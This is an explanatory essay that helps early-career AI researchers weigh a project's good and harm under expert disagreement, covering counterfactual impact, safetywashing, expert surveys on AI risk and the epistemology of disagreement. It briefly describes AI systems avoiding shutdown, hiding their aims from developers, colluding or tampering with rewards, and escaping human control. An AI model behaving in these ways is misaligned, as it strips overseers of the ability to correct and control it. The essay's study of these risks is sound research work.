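# How early-career AI researchers can judge whether a project does good or harm when experts disagree

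## What it means for a research project to do good or harm

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from building more capable systems to finding out how existing ones fail and whom they hurt. Many people who enter the field want their first projects to do some good, but they get conflicting advice. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it thought especially well informed whether someone worried about the dangers of AI should take jobs that advance capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at tasks, whatever its effect on safety. *Anonymous advice* prints the eleven replies 80,000 Hours received. One respondent wrote that the main effect of such work at present is to hasten the destruction of everything. Another thought that people concerned about AI dwell too much on the harm of speeding it up, because a single engineer or researcher usually changes little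 and can fairly easily do enough good to outweigh that harm.

These two people disagree about the sign of the work. The sign of a project is whether its total effect, compared with what would have happened without it, is good (positive) or bad (negative). How large the effect is makes a separate question, and so does what the researcher meant to do. The inventors of DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs all intended to help humanity, as Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, points out. Written as a formula, the effect is a subtraction:

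effect of a project = expected value of the world with it − expected value of the world without it

"Expected" means an average over the possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability. Much of the difficulty comes from the second term, because nobody can observe the world in which the project did not happen.

### From a result to the people it affects

A research result does little good or harm until other people take it up, somebody deploys a system that uses it, and that system affects people. The effect can stop or change direction at any of these steps.

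Computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images, is a well-documented case. In a 2025 study that Nature Asia summarised, Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues examined more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. The patents are good evidence of uptake but weaker evidence about the last two steps, because counting patents doesn't show how many cameras were installed or whether police forces would have achieved the same result with other techniques.

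A good research result helps nobody if developers don't use it, and often they don't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors and Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers lacked strong enough incentives to use them. The agenda also says that uncertainty about safety slows adoption, so research that reduces the uncertainty brings more AI into use. The agenda counts wider use as a benefit, but whether it is one depends on what companies then deploy.

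Suppose a company releases a model only if it puts the chance of a disaster below 5%, and it estimates 8% for its newest model. A new safety method cuts the risk to 4%, so the company releases the model. Without the method, the model would have stayed in the laboratory, so the method has raised the risk to the public from roughly nothing to 4%. If the company had planned to release the model regardless, the same method would have halved the risk. One respondent to 80,000 Hours made the general point that even a pure gain in safety can endanger people if it leads companies to deploy models they would otherwise have held back.

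### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened otherwise, and it can be negative even when the visible result looks good. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside at an accident and performs CPR. The patient survives but has a permanent spinal injury. With the paramedics' care, the patient would have recovered fully, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the injury. Similarly, a newcomer can do harm by starting a mediocre project on an open topic if a stronger group then drops its plan for a better one because the topic seems taken.

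People often excuse publishing a harmful method by saying that someone else would publish it anyway. They may be partly right. Suppose a newcomer publishes a method that does 12 units of harm a year, and a rival group would have published the same method three months later. The newcomer has caused only three months of extra harm, for a total of −3 units. But the rivals are now free to work on something else. If that work does 5 units of good, the newcomer's total rises to +2. If it is worse than the original method, the total falls below −3. Few newcomers know enough about their rivals' plans to calculate this with any confidence.

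80,000 Hours once promoted a simple version of the argument, even as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, and later apologised for it. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* explains that the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and half of a large harm is still a large harm. Sometimes an employer finds no suitable substitute, and when it does, the first choice was probably better at the job. The article adds that most theories that judge acts by more than their consequences forbid harming someone even if another person would have done the same harm a moment later. A project could therefore have a positive sign, as defined here, and still be wrong to do under such a theory.

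### Disagreements about values, facts and effects

When one researcher thinks a project does more good than harm and another thinks the opposite, they may disagree about which harms matter (values), what AI will do (facts), or what the research changes (effects). It helps to know which, because evidence that would settle one kind of dispute may be useless for another.

Two people can agree that launching superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, has a 10% chance of killing everyone, yet disagree about whether to launch it because only one of them counts future generations. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence lowered death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. On these figures, an immediate launch gives them 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected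 years, compared with 40 if superintelligence is never launched. Launching lengthens their expected lives whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the risk of extinction, so any risk below about 97% would be acceptable by this measure. Someone who also counts every generation that might come later can oppose an immediate launch at the same 10% risk, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay to improve safety would prevent few of them.

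Bostrom calls the first standard person-affecting and the second impersonal. In an online discussion of his paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would endorse the person-affecting view only as one possible component of the truth, not as the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A more precise estimate of the risk would not reconcile the two standards.

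The factual dispute with the highest stakes is over loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Experts differ widely on how likely this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the disagreement to different expectations about future systems' capabilities, their tendency to use those capabilities against human control, and the settings in which people will deploy them. Later evidence has not resolved it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded existing studies on criteria that included whether they measured what they set out to measure and whether their findings would hold outside the test. It concluded that current and near-term models may have some of the worrying properties, but that showing this properly will take stronger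 and more consistent evidence. The review attributes its weak rating of the evidence to the immaturity of the tests and warns against reading it as a finding that the risk is low.

People who share both values and forecasts can still disagree about a project's effects. One respondent to 80,000 Hours considered what would happen if capabilities research brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. In the respondent's view, there would be less time for safety research and regulation, which is bad, but fewer developers would be competing at the critical moment, which is good. World politics would also have less time to change, and the respondent could not say whether that was good or bad. The respondent thought these considerations were of similar size.

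The respondents also disagreed about how much one person adds. One estimated that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher is an increase of 1/6,000. Another held that a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the field's progress. The first estimate gives everyone equal credit, which must understate what top researchers contribute and may overstate what most beginners do. A researcher's share affects the size of their impact but not whether it is good or harmful, and even 1/6,000 of an enormous harm might not be small.

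### Why the labels "safety" and "capabilities" do not settle the sign

The labels "safety" and "capabilities" are less informative than they sound for a newcomer choosing a project, partly because the two properties are hard to separate even in measurement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of twelve capability tests into one score per model, then measured how closely scores on various safety benchmarks (standard tests) correlated with it. For two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the correlations were 78.7% and 62.1%, compared with an average of 67.5% between capability tests. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score simply by training a bigger model, and "safetywashing" means passing off such gains as progress on safety.

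Other tests give different results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores models on their tendency towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability using ratings from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, so the same leaderboard has been used to measure alignment in one paper and capability in another. The correlation can also depend on the scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to identify unsafe conduct in records of AI agents at work. R-Judge's correlation with a general-knowledge test was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to unsafe and harmless records, but 0.16 when it counted only how many harmless records the model recognised as harmless.

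These studies compare scores across models and do not trace how any research affects people. They give reason to distrust the labels, but not to think that safety research does harm. The argument that it sometimes might is based on dual use. Alignment, in the narrow technical sense, means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many alignment techniques that make a future AGI less likely to seize power for itself also make it more useful to a person who wants to seize power. They cite an acknowledgment by Constitutional AI's developers that their method, which trains a model against a set of written principles, also makes harmful systems easier to train.

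Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, say that this is already happening with censorship. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to keep a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. Their cases show that censors use these techniques, but not that censors needed open publication to do so. A government with able engineers might have managed without it.

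One respondent to 80,000 Hours suggested asking specific questions about a project, because they thought labeling it "capabilities" at a glance was little help in judging whether it is good or bad. Does the work remove an obstacle to AGI, such as the cost of training large models? Will it encourage others to invest more? Will it help people do alignment research? How will the researchers use and disclose it?

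### Four projects and three worldviews

We can use an example to try different decision rules on the same choice. A newcomer is choosing between four projects and takes three worldviews seriously. Each worldview is a set of moral and factual beliefs about which harms matter most and how research affects them. The newcomer gives each worldview a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1.

In the "loss of control" worldview (credence 0.40), the harm that matters most is humans losing control over AI. In "present harms" (0.35), it is the damage AI does now, such as surveillance, censorship and the erosion of skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI. In "lost benefits" (0.25), the emphasis is on the harm caused by delay. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other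 tragedies at 170,000 a day, many of which advanced AI might prevent.

| Project | Loss of control (0.40) | Present harms (0.35) | Lost benefits (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly published method for more obedient AI assistants | −40 | −5 | +30 |
| Public audit of a deployed system | +2 | +20 | −2 |
| Interpretability tool for detecting deception in models | +60 | −5 | +5 |
| Replication study that mainly teaches skills | +1 | +2 | +2 |

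The numbers are invented for illustration. Each is in units per year, measured against what would have happened without the project. Putting them on a common scale requires the large assumption that 10 units under one worldview matter exactly as much as 10 under another.

The method for making assistants obedient scores −40 under "loss of control" because assistants that follow instructions sell well, and the money speeds up work on more powerful systems that nobody yet knows how to control. It scores −5 under "present harms" because censors and manipulators can copy it, and +30 under "lost benefits" because more useful assistants reach hospitals and laboratories sooner.

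The audit gets its +20 from exposing faults that hurt people today and pressing the company to fix them. It gets a small positive score for "loss of control" because outside scrutiny is a good habit to establish, even if today's product reveals little about later ones. It gets a small negative score for "lost benefits" because the prospect of bad publicity slows some useful launches.

Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model. A tool that detects deception scores +60 under "loss of control" because developers could catch a model hiding its aims before they come to depend on it. The tool scores −5 under "present harms" because a clean result can falsely reassure people about a product whose harms have nothing to do with deception. It scores +5 under "lost benefits" because people can deploy a model more widely when they trust it.

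The replication study has a small positive value in every column because a checked result is slightly more useful to anyone, whatever their purpose. Small values are probably realistic for a first project. One respondent to 80,000 Hours said that the vast majority of student projects end up mattering very little, and that students should probably pick the one that would teach them most.

The −40 is the most disputable figure in the table because it reflects one side of a dispute about effects. The same respondent argued that aligning language models makes them more useful without much improving their understanding of the world, which many regard as the main source of danger, and that such work should reduce the risk. A newcomer who found that convincing would put a positive number in the same cell, and could still fear loss of control as much as before.

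## What surveys show about expert disagreement over AI harms

The newcomer in the example gave the "loss of control" worldview a credence of 0.40. One way to check that number is to see what people who work on AI believe, but two detailed recent studies seem to contradict each other. In one, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI does catastrophic or irreversible harm, as their greatest worry. In the other, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe within five years. Much of the gap arises because the studies asked different people different questions.

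### One greatest worry

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of people who had posted AI papers to a large online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The researchers emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis uses only the 4,260 completed responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents came from 92 countries, but the survey was only in English.

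In their own words, 3,718 respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

The figure of about 3% depends on where the team drew the boundaries between categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding these to the original figure gives 12.0%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories and some of these answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. Even 12% would mean that most researchers worry more about something else. Karanam, who did most of the sorting,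 explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Karanam thinks the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems.

In the same survey, 87% of respondents said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said that the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 survey of the UK public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes people who think the benefits and risks are about equal, so it is weaker evidence of optimism than it looks. It is also a judgement about AI as a whole, and a researcher can believe that AI does more good than harm and still think that a new method for tracking faces in a crowd does more harm than good.

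Some of the disagreement about harms comes from disagreement about what AI will become. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). These answers are more than two years old, and people may have changed their minds about AGI since.

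### A probability for each of 24 risks

The second study used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgements in rounds. Participants answer anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and participants can revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and the extra rounds let people correct answers that came from misreading a question. If people still disagree at the end, they probably do hold different views.

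*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round. Some were invited, and others volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the organisers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable AI models).

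For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected by 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

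Under business as usual, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), and the centralisation of power (18.0%). With pragmatic precautions, five estimates stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The estimate for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones dropped by 8 percentage points, to 9%.

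An outcome counts as "catastrophic" here if it causes more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or harm that is hard to quantify, such as a total surveillance state. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. A participant who imagined $120 billion in losses from AI-assisted fraud would have put their points in the same category as one who imagined an engineered pandemic. The 10% therefore includes outcomes far less severe than extinction.

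The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed. A mean of 10% could come from a panel in which everyone said 10%, or from one in which a tenth of the members said 100% and the rest said 0%. Saeri and colleagues report that participants differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record. Adding the 24 probabilities together would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

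The panel may well have been more worried than experts in general. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably care about it, and these participants each rated the risks they had chosen to specialise in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that in forecasting tournaments, specialists have tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a strong record of accurate predictions have.

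### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) During a summer fellowship, Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

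Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. People who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective. In the "uncontrollable agent" perspective, sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People with the "controllable tool" perspective usually wanted AGI built sooner.

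The clusters are made of correlated answers, and many respondents don't fit neatly into either. For example, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention.

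Safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from the same fellowship as Field.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to do some of the same things to achieve them, such as avoid being switched off. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

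The survey included a small experiment to see whether arguments change minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random:

- Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, summarising the case for worrying about alignment
- Bill Joy's older warning about the dangers of new technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, for comparison, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction

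Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading the passages. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to conclude that any passage had an effect.

Field sees this as support for the idea that the two perspectives are hard to shift, but the evidence is weak. Only 87 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is probably too short to overturn views formed over years of work. A long argument with a colleague might do more.

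### Why the results seem to conflict

The Delphi study offers a test of how much the choice of question matters, because Saeri and colleagues also asked their panel to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%. If the choices had been spread evenly over the 24 risks, each would have got 12.5%. Only 21.6% of the panel chose dangerous capabilities, even though its specialists put the chance of catastrophe from that risk above 20%.

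Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

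Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 5% and is nearly certain that AI-generated misinformation will damage elections. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the 5% would be the median answer. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, the same researcher might well write "misinformation" and be counted among the 97% who did not put existential risk first.

Each team could be accused of choosing a question that suits its own concerns. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers Grace and colleagues invited to take their 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he declined because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey lost some of its lowest estimates of risk. Grace and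 colleagues took steps to limit and measure this kind of bias, but it is hard to know what non-respondents think. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the survey's framing, and they argue that policymakers should concentrate on risks the public already worries about. Their own question has the opposite weakness, because it asks for only one worry and so can't show that many people take a risk seriously if few put it first.

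Results depend at least as much on who is asked. In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk. The median was 25%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The question didn't specify AI as the cause, and at least one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. One commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a still higher average, 50.5%, on a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from AI researchers partly to who chose to attend, and also to the changed wording and the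 two years of progress between the surveys.

Policy specialists have other worries. In a 2026 survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the top concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

Experts' answers also depend heavily on the size of the harm. In the ninth wave of a panel survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about a fairly small disaster and an enormous one. The table compares their answers with those from the other surveys.

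| Outcome | Period | Who answered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | AI experts, mid-2026 | 62% (median) |
| "Catastrophic" harm from dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Delphi panel, late 2025 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, if AI progress is rapid | By 2030 | AI experts, mid-2026 | 1% (median) |
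| The same, if AI progress is slow | By 2030 | AI experts, mid-2026 | 0.08% (median) |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | No date given | AI researchers, October 2023 | 5% (median) |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% (median) |

The experts on the 2026 panel thought that a serious AI accident or attack was more likely than not, but that mass death on a global scale by 2030 was very unlikely. Someone could make experts seem alarmed by quoting only the first forecast, or calm by quoting only the second.

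Some disagreement remains even after matching the questions as closely as possible. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller kind of event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Very roughly, that implies a probability of 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%, for any AI-driven event of that size by then. The Delphi panel gave a probability of more than 20% for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, with a much higher threshold for deaths. The Delphi panel therefore looks more pessimistic, although the figures are not strictly comparable because its definition of catastrophe includes harms like the loss of privacy and does not require a single event.

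### Two communities that rarely write together

People who hold the "present harms" and "loss of control" worldviews often belong to separate research communities, known as AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper in the set.

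The division between people is less sharp, since 51% of the 4,564 authors on the map had keywords from both safety and ethics across their papers. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the ordinary shape of scientific networks, in which a few people have a great many co-authors. Chains of five co-author links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, which is a better sign of separation.

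Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two complaints. Critics of AI safety say its focus on unlikely future disasters takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Critics of AI ethics say calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. These complaints may well keep some people apart, but we can't tell how many from co-authorship records, because researchers also tend to write with people in their own department, whom they meet at the same conferences.

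In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers combined the two fields' problems in depth, and 32 confronted the other field. Most of those 32 were ethics papers that rejected how safety researchers frame the issues.

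The scoring involved a good deal of judgement. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the researchers' scores and the model's was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later figures are a less independent check. "Disengaged" is also a strong word for many of these papers, since someone studying how image classifiers cope with noisy data has no particular reason to discuss either discrimination or an AI takeover.

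AI ethics and AI safety share more problems than their publishing habits suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, malicious use, and ways to make AI systems reflect human values. Other problems are studied mostly by one field. Ethics papers cover racial disparities and automated decisions that people can't appeal, while safety papers cover outsiders tampering with an AI agent's reward signals and agents colluding with one another.

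Researchers who work on the same topic may still disagree about a project. In interpretability, ethics researchers often ask whether people affected by an automated decision get an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers more often want to monitor and control what happens inside the model. The interpretability tool in the example was built for safety and scored −5 under "present harms". If the newcomer extended it to help people contest decisions too, the score might rise above zero. Talking to researchers from the other field early on would be an easy way to find such changes.

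### From survey results to a newcomer's credences

None of these surveys included a question about whether a particular project does more good than harm, and their results can't simply be converted into credences. A newcomer who replaced the 0.40 with 0.034, because 3.4% of researchers put existential risk first, would confuse the popularity of a worry with the probability that it is justified. The safety leaders' 25% would be no better, because it is a probability of one outcome, while a worldview also includes beliefs about which harms matter and how research affects them.

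People who agree that a risk is high can still disagree about what work would reduce it. The same 59 safety leaders leaned slightly towards spending fewer resources on takeover by misaligned AI, while 73% wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. When asked to choose up to three fields that most need significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research. These answers give a newcomer reason not to assume that worried experts would all welcome another technical safety project. However, they are opinions about where extra resources should go, and a field that already has enough can still do good work.

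Estimates of risk also leave out the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the tenth wave of the panel survey, forecasts for a world of rapid progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy. The ninth wave had linked rapid progress to a higher risk of catastrophe. Someone who accepts both sets of forecasts could therefore judge a project that speeds up AI to be good or bad, depending on how they weigh longer lives against a higher risk of catastrophe.

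The surveys give newcomers a reason not to be too sure of any one worldview, because people who know the field well hold very different views. Someone whose credence in one worldview is close to 1 should be able to say what people with other views have missed. The surveys are little help with the most disputable figure in the example, the −40 for more obedient assistants. That figure depends on whether better assistants speed up work on systems that nobody can control, and none of the surveys included a question about that.

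## Whether debate and track records show a newcomer whom to believe

Counting experts doesn't settle a newcomer's credences, so the newcomer might try to work out which experts deserve more trust. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that this raised the question of what makes people experts if they differ that much about something so important.

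Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice lacks the time or ability to become an expert first, and has no opinions on the subject firm enough to test the experts against. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments the two experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

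Someone starting out in AI research knows more than Goldman's novice about some things. They can spot a badly designed experiment in a paper, for example. But they usually can't tell whether a method will change what companies build five years from now, so they depend on other people's judgement about that.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if they can. Expert arguments usually mix the two. In the case against the method for more obedient assistants, a newcomer can check whether companies advertise how well their assistants follow instructions. But they can't tell whether the extra sales bring dangerous systems forward by a week or by two years, and experts may not be able to either.

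A novice who can't assess the arguments can still watch how well the experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never does, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to credit the first with more expertise. He warns that a quick, smooth answer may show only practice at debating. On AI risk, this test seldom shows which side has more expertise, because both sides have had years to prepare replies. Reading one side's case may have little effect, but Field's short experiment was too small to confirm this.

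Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement between experts, because authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the authorities consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can train a model. It is much weaker evidence that they can foresee how such models will affect elections or human control, because examiners could not have checked those predictions.

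Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap might exist because companies mainly paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising, but a reader would be unwise to ignore it.

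Goldman says a novice can reasonably prefer the unbiased expert when there is good evidence that only one of two experts is biased. Disagreements about AI often don't meet that condition, because an employee of a frontier AI company may own shares that gain value as sales rise, and a safety organisation may depend on donors who think the risk is high. He also notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, in which case asking a second member won't expose the problem.

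### Why many experts from one school may count for little

It seems natural to side with the larger group of experts. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when this is a mistake. Let H be the claim that a certain project does more harm than good, and suppose that an expert, X, believes H. The strength of that evidence is a ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

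If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 3, and a newcomer who began at 50% should move to 75%. Now a second expert, Y, agrees. The newcomer should multiply the first ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

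The table applies this to some invented cases. Each "near-follower" has a 0.90 probability of agreeing with the first expert if H is true and a 0.75 probability if H is false, which gives a ratio of 1.2.

| Who believes H | Combined ratio | Newcomer's probability for H, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 3 | 75% |
| One expert and five pure followers | 3 | 75% |
| One expert and five near-followers | 7.5 | 88% |
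| Two independent experts | 9 | 90% |
| Six independent experts | 729 | 99.9% |

Six people from one school can be weaker evidence for a view than two who reached it separately. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts reached their views independently unless there is evidence that they didn't. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person.

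The 59 safety leaders who answered a survey at an invitation-only summit probably form a school of thought, since people who attend such a summit tend to read the same essays and know one another. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, may form one too. They earned their reputation on questions where assuming that little will change is often correct.

An expert who learned a view from someone else still adds evidence by agreeing with it if they thought of objections the other person had missed and found answers to them. A newcomer can ask experts how they reached their views and what they thought before they joined their current group. Agreement between an AI ethics researcher and an AI safety researcher may also be stronger evidence than agreement between two colleagues, because the two communities rarely write together.

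### Peer disagreement and people who are nobody's peer

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in their head that each person owes $43, and another, just as reliable at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen takes the conciliatory view that both should become much less confident. Neither can dismiss the other by pointing to their own sum, because the sum is what they disagree about.

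Adam Elga defends a precise version, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before you hear what an adviser thinks, you can estimate how likely each of you is to be right if you disagree. Elga says that when you do disagree, you should stick to that estimate, which is 50–50 for peers.

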